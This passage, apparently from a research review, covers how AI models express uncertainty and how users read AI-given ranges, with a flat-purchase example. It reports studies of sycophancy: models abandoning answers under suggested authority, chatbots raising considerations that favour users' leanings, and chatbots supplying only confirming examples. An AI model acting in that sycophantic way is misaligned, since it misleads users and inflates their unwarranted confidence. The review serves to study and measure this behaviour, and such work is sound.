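Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", because the model gives up an answer it had chosen every time. They call switching at higher entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity" and compare it to a person deferring to someone who may know better. Most tests of sycophancy combine the two. On economics, for example, Mistral 3.2 switched in 19.8% of all cases but in only 13.5% of those where it had been certain.

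The results behind these averages vary widely by model and topic. Llama 3.3 switched on 7% of the economics questions when certain and 77% when uncertain, while Olmo 3.1's switching rate hardly changed on treatment or business questions. For GPT-5.4, the increase ranged from 1.4 points on diagnosis to 16.5 on economics. The test also can't fully support the labels. A model that gives the same answer 100 times may still have been close to choosing another, and some switching under uncertainty may be sycophantic too.

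Part of the increase may arise simply because a model that spreads its answers over several options is more likely to be offered one it already found plausible. Guo and colleagues checked this by choosing the suggestion according to how often the model had picked it before. Plausible suggestions did produce more switching, but GPT-5.4 still switched more as its uncertainty grew when the suggestion was the option it had picked least. Models also generally switched more often when the suggestion came from "the attending physician" or a panel of senior economists than when it was not presented as anyone's opinion.

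These results suggest that an honestly uncertain answer may be the easiest for a user to shift towards the end of the range they prefer, though no study described here has tested this on ranges. The user's 8% is already inside the assistant's range, so an uncertain model could find it plausible and agree without contradicting itself. If the assistant had answered "between 1% and 5%", it would have to take back that range to call 8% realistic. Mentioning years of experience as a landlord could make the assistant more likely to agree.

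An assistant might instead keep its range under pressure. In the multiple-choice test, a model could accept the suggestion only by dropping its first answer, whereas an assistant with a range can repeat it and explain where 8% falls. Models also tend to favour what they have already said, which might make an assistant defend its first range even against good evidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in the four options of a question, which should total 100%, added up to between 198% and 315% when each option was presented as the model's own answer, and between 135% and 243% when it came from the user.

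An assistant should change its estimate when the user gives it new information. If the user reports that three similar flats in the building returned 8% last year, a careful forecaster would raise the estimate by an amount that depends on how uncertain the earlier estimate was. The question "So 8% is realistic?" adds no information, so the assistant should leave its distribution unchanged. The suggestions in Guo and colleagues' test also gave no evidence beyond the claimed authority of whoever made them, so the test measures how readily models change their estimates, but not whether they change them by the right amount when they have a reason to.

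### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. The spec ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer last, below no answer. Models should normally express uncertainty in everyday language, but give percentages or formal ranges when the user asks for them or would benefit from them. They should also avoid vague replies that leave it unclear how certain they are.

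On the follow-up question, the same document says that the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user words the question, and that a model should not change its position just to agree. By that standard, an assistant should state the same probability of an 8% return to a hopeful buyer as to a doubtful one.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and discourages deliberate vagueness. Answering only "yes, 8% is within the range" would be hard to reconcile with this guidance if it left the buyer thinking that an 8% return was likely.

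Neither company's rules set a target for how often a model's ranges should contain the true value. A model could follow the rules on tone by hedging politely and refusing to flatter, while its 90% ranges contained the true value only 70% of the time. Because OpenAI's default is to express uncertainty in everyday language, a buyer who wants a range with a stated probability may have to ask for one.

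## What do users do with uncertain advice from AI?

Some experiments on AI advice measure reliance, meaning how closely people follow the advice. Others measure direction, meaning whether people end up nearer to what they already favoured. For example, an assistant might tell a flat buyer that the return will be between −3% and 9%, a range centred on 3%. If the buyer expected 8% before reading this and now expects 6%, they have relied on the assistant to some extent. If they expected 3% and now expect 6%, they have moved towards the higher return they hoped for.

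In the studies below, people received advice from real or simulated AI systems, so the findings are more directly relevant to assistants than research on forecasts and dictator games. But most of the studies gave people no reason to want a particular answer.

### Wide ranges and first guesses

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested how people use price ranges from a simulated AI. In the first of two experiments, 80 people in the US estimated the prices of 12 houses from four facts, such as the number of bedrooms and the living space. After each guess they read the AI's range and could revise their answer. The ranges went from plus or minus 3% around a midpoint to plus or minus 90%. Participants did not see the midpoint, but the researchers used it to measure reliance:

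weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (midpoint − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they moved all the way to the midpoint. People gave less weight to wider ranges, which was sensible because Holstein and colleagues had placed the midpoints of wide ranges further from the true prices. Whether the first estimate was already inside the range made an even larger difference. The researchers' statistical model implies the following weights.

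| Width of the AI's range | First guess outside the range | First guess inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 10% | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Plus or minus 50% | 0.62 to 0.71 | 0.27 to 0.32 |
| Plus or minus 90% | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.33 |

The lower number in each cell is for participants who learned that the AI was unsure because it had seen too few similar houses, and the higher number is for those who learned that prices themselves vary. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

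If these weights applied to the flat, a buyer who first expected 8% would be inside the range of −3% to 9%. They would move 30% of the way to the centre, to 6.5%, and buy. With a range of 1% to 5%, they would be outside it and would move 83% of the way, to about 3.9%, just below the 4% threshold.

Even without wishful thinking, people might revise a guess less when it falls inside the range. If they picture the range as a uniform distribution, Bayes' rule only cuts off the part of their prior that lies outside it, so a guess well inside hardly moves. The Bayesian formula for two normal distributions cannot explain the difference, because it uses the same weight whether or not the guess is inside the range. People whose guesses fell inside may also have known more about house prices. In either case, a buyer can keep a figure they like because the range seems to confirm it.

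The experiment could not have detected much selective reading. The most accurate participants earned a bonus, and nobody had a stake in whether the price was high or low. Holstein and colleagues also excluded answers that moved away from the midpoint of the range, treating them as probable noise. Suppose a buyer expects 5%, reads "between −3% and 9%", and raises the estimate to 7%. The midpoint is 3%, so the weight of advice is (7 − 5) / (3 − 5) = −1, and they would exclude the answer even though it is a clear sign of wishful reading.

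In the second experiment, another 80 people estimated the prices of 16 apartments. Some saw only a range, while others also saw each kind of uncertainty behind it rated from "very low" to "very high". The average weight people gave the advice was similar in the two groups, at 0.48 and 0.45. Among those who saw the ratings, the average fell from 0.88 when both kinds were very low to 0.18 when both were very high, and at that level the typical participant ignored the advice altogether. An exploratory analysis suggested that the ratings made people more likely to reject highly uncertain advice. Explaining why a range is wide could therefore lead some buyers to return to their own first guess, which may be the figure they were hoping for.

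### Choosing an end on purpose

A person can pick one end of a range without believing the true value lies there. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 laypeople about paper prototypes of AI tools, including one that estimated house prices. The prototype could give a single price of 650,000 or a range of 638,000 to 662,000. One participant said they would ask for 662,000 if they wanted a high price and 638,000 if they wanted to sell quickly, because "people will always bargain too".

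A seller can reasonably use a range to choose an asking price of 662,000 while expecting to get 650,000. They would be reading the range selectively only if they then counted on getting the higher price, for example by borrowing against it. If an experiment records what people do with a range but not what they believe, researchers could mistake a bargaining position for wishful thinking.

Other participants were less fond of ranges. One thought the range of house prices showed "too much fluctuation", and another trusted a narrow range more because it suggested the AI had enough data. These remarks come from interviews with 32 people about prototypes, so they cannot establish how common each view is.

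### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of hedged wording, run in September 2023 with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers collected beforehand from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. For some of these participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

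Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedging. They also answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9%. The researchers added the hedges at random, so a hedge did not show which answers were wrong. The hedges may have made people more careful, since people more often reported searching the internet after a hedged answer. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

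People without AI got 74.2% right, so the hedging mostly reduced the harm done by a system that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate assistant, the same caution could lead users to reject good advice. The experiment also provides little evidence on whether users favor the end of a range that suits them, because yes-or-no answers have no range and participants had no stake in the medical facts.

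Newer interfaces try to show users where an answer is uncertain. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one that marks doubtful details in a long answer, ranks them, explains what might be wrong and suggests how to check. Eighteen regular users of language models each reviewed one answer with this system and another with simpler labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. They could make only five checks per answer.

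Participants took about 22 minutes with U-Lens, compared with 29 with the simpler labels. They made an average of 0.13 checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75. Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant in such a small study. Some participants worried that they would overlook errors in the unmarked text.

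Mei and colleagues measured how well people chose which claims to check, but on subjects such as biographies and historical events, where they had little reason to favour one answer. Someone who wants to buy a flat and can check five claims might check five about repair costs and none about rising rents. A list that ranks claims by how doubtful they are could discourage this, but only if the buyer followed it.

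### Do chats push people further the way they lean?

The best evidence on direction comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten tasks drawn at random from a set of 30. In one, participants divided $3 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they forecast the stock market, split money between savings and shares, or worked out a tax bill. The set came from an earlier study by other researchers, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick tasks that suited a particular result.

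After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned either to make their final decision straight away or to discuss it first with a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. The chatbot used either GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. Participants began the chat with an editable, ready-made message that described the task and their leaning.

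Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by listing 201 considerations for and against the possible decisions. Another AI model recorded which considerations came up in each of about 10,000 conversations, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. It also agreed with participants more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks, and flattered them more than it criticised them.

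One might expect such conversations to drive people apart, with generous participants giving more and selfish ones giving less. To test this, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final decisions of people who had leaned up (towards a higher number) with those of people who had leaned down. They measured everything in standard deviations of the decisions that people made without a chat:

change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

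The chat lowered decisions by 0.113 among people leaning up and raised them by 0.103 among people leaning down. The gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22, from 1.03 without a chat to about 0.81, even though the chatbot mostly supported what people already wanted to do.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the narrowing was at least marginally significant in only ten. The one marginally significant widening was in a task about how much participants would pay for coffee, and with 30 tasks, one such result could easily be chance. The change in the gap did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and those that depended on taste.

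Part of the narrowing may be an artefact. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and if nearly everyone who leans towards one option chooses it, any random change of mind brings the groups closer together. Using participants' confidence in their choices on these tasks, instead of the choices themselves, reduced the overall effect to 0.13, which was still clearly convergence.

Of 249 researchers surveyed from economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% had predicted the opposite, that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The survey had first asked how sycophantic they thought the chatbot would be, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may have made respondents expect more harm.

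### More flattery, less convergence

In a third condition, the chatbot had instructions to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". These raised the share of supportive considerations to 77% and doubled the chatbot's preference for them to 59 percentage points. The gap then shrank by only 0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. The more sycophantic chatbot therefore removed most of the convergence but did not widen the gap.

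This result also counts against the idea that obvious flattery makes people suspicious and leads them to reconsider. If suspicion explained the convergence, a more flattering chatbot should have produced more of it.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people's views moved closer together because the chats gave them useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot made participants more accurate. The gap also narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts, raised a larger share of opposing arguments or, in tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to it. It did not narrow more in longer chats, so extra time to think is a less likely explanation. These comparisons are correlational, because the researchers did not assign the content of each chat at random.

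They also suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. The flat shows how this could work. Suppose one reader expects a return of 8% and another expects 0%, and each gives the assistant's central estimate a weight w of 0.4. The assistant's information points to 3%, but it adds a slant to please each of them, upwards for the first and downwards for the second. If both readers subtract the slant they expect, then

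new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + 2w × (slant − expected slant)

If both readers expect the assistant to slant its answer by one point, they end up at 6.0% and 1.2%, the same as with an honest assistant. If neither expects the slant, they end up at 6.4% and 0.8%, still much closer together than they began. An unexpected slant would have to exceed four points to leave them further apart than they began. This fits the finding that extra sycophancy weakened convergence without reversing it. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, perhaps because they knew what to expect.

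Participants found the more sycophantic version of the chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that user preference may not make such chatbots more common. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the 60 ready-made opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On average, every model's replies favoured the user's leaning, but for about three quarters of the models they did so less than the replies of the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

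### What this means for selective reading

The experiment makes it less likely that ordinary conversations with AI move most users steadily towards what they already favour. But a narrower gap does not show that people read the advice fairly. Suppose the readers who expect 8% and 0% also wish for a high and a low return respectively, each as strongly as the earlier buyer with k = 0.15. Multiplying k by the variance of their updated beliefs, about 5.4, gives a lean of 0.8 points towards the return each wants. They end up at 6.8% and 0.4%, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.4 even though both have read the assistant's range selectively. Without the wishes, it would have shrunk to 4.8.

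People can also lean towards an answer without wishing it were true. Someone who leans towards a high tax estimate, for example, presumably doesn't hope that the tax is high. In the task with the stranger, people may well have wanted a reason to keep the money, but their decision doesn't show what they believed. The flat example combines a belief about the return with a strong wish to buy, and few of the 30 tasks involve both a belief and a strong wish. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and point to studies of politics and personal conflicts.

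The researchers did not vary the format of the chatbot's replies, which were about two sentences long, or compare ranges with single figures. A chatbot that argues against a purchase gives the buyer a reason to reconsider, while a range with no explanation lets hopeful and doubtful buyers each pick the figure that suits them. If specific information helps people agree, wide ranges might help less.

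There seems to be no published experiment that randomly varies whether an assistant answers with a range and then measures whether users settle on a value nearer the end they prefer. Experiments with a fixed answer would also miss part of what happens in a real chat, where the user can push back and an uncertain model may change its answer in response.

### When the AI supplies only confirming examples

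Conversations with AI can also make people more confident in a mistaken idea. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested this with a game in which 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants stated their guess and how sure they were, received another set from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, and repeated this until they had seen three sets.

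A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the guess looks right, but the set fits the true rule equally well. A set such as 2-8-14 would show the guess was wrong. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its examples.

| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
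| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Gave sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one that deliberately confirmed people's guesses, and it inflated their confidence about as much. Random sets led to five times as many discoveries as the ordinary chatbot. But the difference between confirming and contradicting sets was not statistically significant, so the results do not isolate the effect of confirmation very well.

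The paper also shows mathematically that this can happen to someone with no wish at all. Suppose a player thinks that "goes up by two" and "all even" are equally likely, and that a set chosen under the second rule would happen to go up by two 10% of the time. The player guesses "goes up by two", and the chatbot produces a set to match. If the player takes it for an independent example of the true rule, Bayes' rule gives

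0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91

The player is now 91% sure, and would be 99% sure after a second such set. But the chatbot chooses each set to fit the player's guess, so the sets contain no information about which rule is true. Across many players who guess each rule half the time, the average belief in "goes up by two" stays at 50%, even though each player becomes more certain.

A buyer could make the same mistake by asking the assistant for examples of flats that returned 8% or more. The examples may all be real, but the buyer would have received them even if most flats did badly. The risk comes from follow-up questions like this one and not from the calibrated range, which does not depend on the buyer's guess.

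These results are compatible with those of Conlon and Schwardmann. In their chats, more than a third of the considerations went against the participant's leaning, and the chatbot often had useful information about the task. In the number game, participants needed counterexamples, and a chatbot that supplied only matching sets gave them none. The game also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that some chatbots help less than others, but not that they leave people worse off than having no chatbot.

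### Agreement as no news

People may also react very differently to advice that agrees with them and advice that does not. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that the person in each one was over 21. Participants then received advice from an AI that had estimated the person's age from the same photograph, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers.

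When participants were already at least 90% sure that someone was over 21 and the AI agreed, they changed their answers by less than one percentage point on average. When they initially put the chance at 10% or less and the AI said "Over 21", they raised their estimate from 2.5% to 32% on average. Those who started just below 50% moved by only about 8 points.

Compared with what Bayes' rule predicts, participants revised middling beliefs too little and extreme beliefs too much. The AI's advice was "Over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and about 30% of those who were not, so that advice should multiply the odds by about 2.8. A belief of 45% should then rise to 69%, and one of 2.5% to only about 7%. The half of participants who knew how accurate the AI was updated in much the same way as the rest. Those who said 2.5% may have realised that they could not be so sure, which would make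 their large revisions more sensible.

Kovach and colleagues found that average behaviour was described better by a model in which people treat advice as a condition their belief has to meet than by a flexible version of Bayes' rule. If their belief already meets the condition, they keep it. If not, they move part of the way to the nearest belief that does. However, fewer than half of the participants individually passed the test for ignoring advice that agreed with their belief.

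If people revised an estimate only when it fell outside the AI's range, a buyer who expects 8% would not change it after reading "between −3% and 9%", but would move part of the way to 5% after reading "between 1% and 5%". Holstein and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern: people whose first guess lay inside the range still moved about 30% of the way to the midpoint. Participants in the face experiment had no preference about anyone's age, so a habit of leaving confirmed beliefs alone could look like selective reading in people who also hope their first guess is right. The experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, because the people who moved most held firm beliefs that the AI contradicted.

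### Are users motivated reasoners?

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review, argues that people come to language models with conclusions they prefer and a desire to save effort. They ask leading questions, receive agreeable answers, and stop once an answer sounds coherent. They then feel that an independent authority has confirmed what they thought. The review calls this "artificial confidence" because it comes from the way the conversation works rather than from the evidence.

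The review bases its argument on earlier research and does not test it. Some parts are well supported, since studies have found that users ask slanted questions and that models give sycophantic answers. The number game also shows how confidence can grow without new information, but its players had no preferred rule, so it is not evidence that wishes cause this growth. The review acknowledges that a critical user can get real help from a model, and suggests research into when each outcome occurs. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence, which suggests that the helpful outcome is common even among people who were not selected for being disciplined.

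However, their experiment could not test whether people stop as soon as they hear what they want, because every chat had to last at least two and a half minutes. That gave the chatbot time to raise objections, whereas a buyer at home can close the conversation as soon as the assistant mentions 9%.

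## Does adding a best estimate help?

If the assistant had told the buyer that its best estimate for the flat was 3%, the buyer would have found it harder to conclude that the figure was 6%. But a best estimate can draw attention away from the range, or make the assistant seem to know more than it does. Most of the relevant experiments used sports forecasts, news articles or climate reports, and only one of those described below used an AI system.

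### Four answers about the flat

The assistant can report the same distribution in at least four ways. The last column of the table shows what each answer allows a reader to believe about the chance of beating the other investment, which pays 4%. This assumes the reader knows the range leaves out 5% of the probability on each side.

| Form | What the assistant writes | Chance of a return above 4% |
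|---|---|---|
| Bare range | "There is a 90% chance that the return will be between −3% and 9%." | About 5% to 95% |
| Centre alone | "My best estimate is 3%. The return is as likely to be higher as lower." | 0% to 50% |
| Centre with range | "My best estimate is 3%, with equal chances of more or less. There is a 90% chance that the return will be between −3% and 9%." | About 5% to 50% |
| Equally likely outcomes | "These ten returns are equally likely: −3%, −0.8%, 0.5%, 1.6%, 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.4%, 5.5%, 6.8% and 9%." | About 40% |

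A hopeful buyer who sees only the range can suppose that most of the probability lies near the top. Seeing only the centre rules that out, because half of the probability must lie below 3%, but the buyer still can't tell how sure the assistant is. Suppose the earlier reader, who expected 8% with a standard deviation of 3 points, uses Bayes' rule to combine that with the assistant's estimate. If they assume the assistant's 90% range is plus or minus 2 points, they end up at 3.7% and leave the money where it is. If they assume plus or minus 10 points, they end up at 7.0% and buy. They also don't learn that there is a 21% chance of losing money.

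Giving the centre with the range removes both kinds of guesswork, but the reader still has to guess the shape of the distribution on each side of the centre. "Best estimate" can also mean the median, the mean or the most likely value. All three are 3% for this flat, but with a lopsided distribution the median could be 3% and the mean above 4%, so the assistant should say which one it means.

The list of outcomes leaves the buyer the least to guess. They can count four returns above 4% and two below zero. They can still dwell on the 9% return, but they can see that it is only one of ten outcomes.

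None of these answers would stop a buyer who understands the distribution but still leans towards the top of the range. In Thaler's model of wishful thinking, stating the best estimate changes nothing for a reader who has already worked it out. It should help most when the buyer's wishful reading depends on being unsure what the range means. It also gives the doubtful spouse a number to compare with the buyer's.

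### Does a range make people ignore the centre?

Developers might worry that users will reject a best estimate if the assistant admits how uncertain it is. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn bonuses for accuracy. In ten studies, people predicted the results of basketball, baseball or American football games. In the other two, they predicted US COVID-19 deaths and how 100 people had answered a survey.

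After making their own prediction, participants saw a best guess. It came from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a human advisor in two. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example that two teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. In the remaining study, they chose the model's guess 49.6% of the time with a range and 50.6% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gains were small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies.

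Ranges seem to have made the advice more credible. In the survey study, participants rated the same best guesses as more accurate when they came with a range. In one baseball study, people chose the advisor's guesses 35.4% of the time with a range and 31.1% without, even though the guesses were random numbers. An assistant could therefore become more persuasive by adding ranges even if its estimates were poor.

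Every participant saw a best guess, so these studies show only the effect of adding a range to it. They do not show how adding a best guess would affect someone who has read only "between −3% and 9%".

The COVID-19 study also suggests that a range can reassure people whose predictions already fall inside it. Among participants whose first prediction fell within the model's range, those who saw the range gave the model's best guess a weight of 0.37, compared with 0.43 for those who did not. Among participants whose first prediction fell outside, seeing the range raised the weight from 0.49 to 0.56. If the weights for people inside the range applied to a buyer who first expected 8%, the centre alone would bring the buyer's estimate down to 5.85%, and the centre with the range only to 6.15%. However, the analysis was exploratory, and in seven of the nine sports studies that allowed the same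 comparison, people inside the range followed the advice slightly more when they saw the range.

Gaertig and Simmons also asked participants in the COVID-19 study whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Biden supporters followed the model more than Trump supporters did, but adding a range had a similar effect on people whatever their politics. This is only weak evidence about selective reading, because the study measured how far people moved towards the model, not whether they favoured a death toll that suited their views.

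### Do ranges cost trust?

One experiment compared a range alone with a range plus a central estimate, although it measured readers' trust, not their estimates. It is the third of five in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Participants read one of three versions of a news article about British unemployment, which said it had fallen by 116,000, by 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, or by between 17,000 and 215,000.

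Compared with the single figure, the bare range lowered trust in the number by about half a point on the rating scale, while the range with a centre had no detectable effect. That favours including a centre, but trust also fell when the article gave the same centre and range as "116,000 (±99,000)". In the next experiment, on migration to the UK, the plus-or-minus format did not significantly reduce trust.

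In pooled results from their four online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range around a central figure lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Trust in the number fell by 0.55 standard deviations when readers were told only that the figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower. In the fifth experiment, with 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% did not detectably change trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

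*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a larger study during the pandemic. Researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a vague statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the vague statement reduced trust in the source. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had no significant effect on trust in current or forecast death figures.

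Unlike Gaertig and Simmons, Kerr and colleagues never found that a range made numbers seem more trustworthy. This may be because participants in the advice studies had just made their own prediction and knew how hard it was. The effects were small in both sets of studies, so fear of losing users' trust is a poor reason for an assistant to hide a range. But a buyer who trusts the assistant completely can still read its answer selectively and point out that the range includes 8%.

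### Pairing words with numbers

An assistant may also describe the chance of a good return in words, which gives the reader a second range to interpret. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that people misread the IPCC's phrases even with access to the official definitions. The researchers proposed including the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

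They later tested this with a national sample of Americans and then in 24 countries. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists 10,792 valid responses in 17 languages for the international study. One group read the IPCC's sentences with its table of definitions, and the other also saw the numerical ranges. The numbers brought people's interpretations closer to what the IPCC meant and helped them tell the phrases apart. The pattern was similar in every country.

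In the American survey, people's interpretations varied with their ideology and their views on climate change, but the benefit of adding numbers did not. This suggests that numbers help even readers who have a reason to prefer one interpretation. It does not show that numbers narrow the gap between conservatives and liberals. If both groups guess too low and numbers raise each group's guesses by ten points, the gap stays the same.

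Better definitions of the words are unlikely to be enough. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) based new definitions on how Americans already understood the IPCC's phrases. British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new definitions 41% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% to 27% for the official ones. Some of this improvement probably came from making the definitions wider; one new version of "very likely" covered 75% to 100%.

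In that version, "unlikely" ran from 15% to 40% and "likely" from 40% to 75%. The flat's 39% chance of beating the other investment would be "unlikely", but 41% would be "likely". An assistant that writes "about 39%" next to the word avoids this problem. Budescu (2016) also recommended that the IPCC let its authors narrow a phrase's range when they know more, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

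### Drawing the distribution

A chart can show the shape of a distribution, which two endpoints leave out. Dieckmann and colleagues found that simple graphs made people's ideas of that shape more alike. A density plot is a curve that is highest over the most likely values. A quantile dotplot uses stacks of dots instead, and each dot represents the same share of the probability. If the assistant drew the flat's distribution with 20 dots, eight would lie above 4% and four below zero.

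Counting dots seems easier than judging areas. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, describes a study in which people read probabilities more accurately from quantile dotplots than from density plots. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites several evaluations in which dotplots worked better than intervals. But many people are unfamiliar with dotplots. In pilot tests for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants thought a dotplot looked vaguer than a density plot at first, but more concrete after the researchers explained it.

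Reading a chart accurately does not always lead to a good decision. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) analysed the choices of 622 people in a game similar to fantasy sports. Each chart showed the points a team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay for the player. Paying was worthwhile only if the team would do better more than 74% of the time.

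Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart: 95% ranges, density plots, quantile dotplots, or animations that showed possible outcomes one after another. Half of each person's charts also had a line marking the mean. Without that line, estimates were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with animations and 14.8 with ranges.

The advantage of dotplots was less clear for decisions. When the distributions were narrow, people made the least biased decisions with density plots without a marked mean or dotplots with one. When the distributions were wide, people paid for the player too readily with every kind of chart. On average, they were willing to pay when the chance of winning was 9.5 percentage points too low to justify the cost. Marking the mean increased this error by about 2 percentage points.

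Many participants seem to have looked mainly at how far apart the two distributions were. Of the 442 who described their method in enough detail, 62% mentioned the distance between the distributions but not their spread. Someone comparing two flats this way would notice that one range is centred on 5% and the other on 4%, but miss how much the ranges overlap.

Kale and colleagues found that marking the mean had only small effects, but their density plots and dotplots already showed the centre as the highest point. A text answer that gives only two endpoints has no such peak, so stating the centre may help more there. Participants had no reason to hope that a particular player was good, so the experiment did not test whether any chart makes wishful thinking harder.

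How uncertainty is displayed may matter less than whether users see it at all. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) gave people a machine-learning model's predictions on questions such as whether a student would pass a course. In the first experiment, with 445 people, those who also saw the model's probability made more accurate choices than those who saw only its prediction, though the difference was barely statistically significant. In the second, with 600 people, there was no detectable difference between showing one probability and showing a distribution, or between using a needle on a dial and using dots.

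These results are directly about AI advice, but the questions were yes-or-no and participants had no stake in the answers. The researchers also used the correct answers to check that the model's probabilities were well calibrated before showing them to anyone, a safeguard that users of an ordinary assistant don't have.

### The risk of false precision

A central estimate on its own doesn't show the chance of losing money. It is even more misleading in the earlier rent cap example, where the average is 3% but the return will probably be near either −1% or 7%. In that case, the assistant should give both figures and say they are equally likely.

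The economist Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" for claims that are more certain than the evidence allows. Kale and colleagues use it for the false impression that error is small or unimportant, which they say arises when charts show an estimate without its uncertainty. This is a good argument against giving a best estimate alone, but a weaker one against giving it with a range, because the range shows how large the error could be.

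Decimal places can also create false precision. Suppose the assistant's average for the flat is 3.4%. Rounding it to 3% raises the expected squared error by only about 1%, from about 13.3 to 13.5, so the extra digit gives the buyer almost no information about the actual return. Rounding does not help if the centre is wrong. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, for example, models put American health figures at less than half their true level. A reader may trust a badly wrong centre more than their own guess at the middle of a range.

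### When the evidence supports no single distribution

Sometimes an assistant knows too little to choose one distribution, which is called deep uncertainty. *Climate Change Assessments*, a paper on using IPCC findings to make decisions, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Karl Popper. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses has good reason to put the chance of heads at one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may also say one half, but without any evidence. A set of possible probabilities might describe their knowledge better.

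Suppose the council proposes a form of rent control that nobody has tried. The assistant can defend several distributions for the flat, with averages from 0% to 6%, and has no basis for preferring any of them. If it says "3%", it gives them equal weight without evidence for doing so.

The philosopher John Broome thinks decision-makers should still use expected values and do their best with the probabilities. The buyer has to decide somehow, and will probably supply a best estimate if the assistant doesn't. Schneider made the same point about emissions scenarios. Critics reply that people may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses.

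*Climate Change Assessments* also describes rules for choosing without a single distribution. The most cautious rule judges each option by its lowest average, which is 0% for the flat, so the buyer keeps the other investment. A more flexible rule mixes the lowest and highest averages:

value = a × lowest average + (1 − a) × highest average

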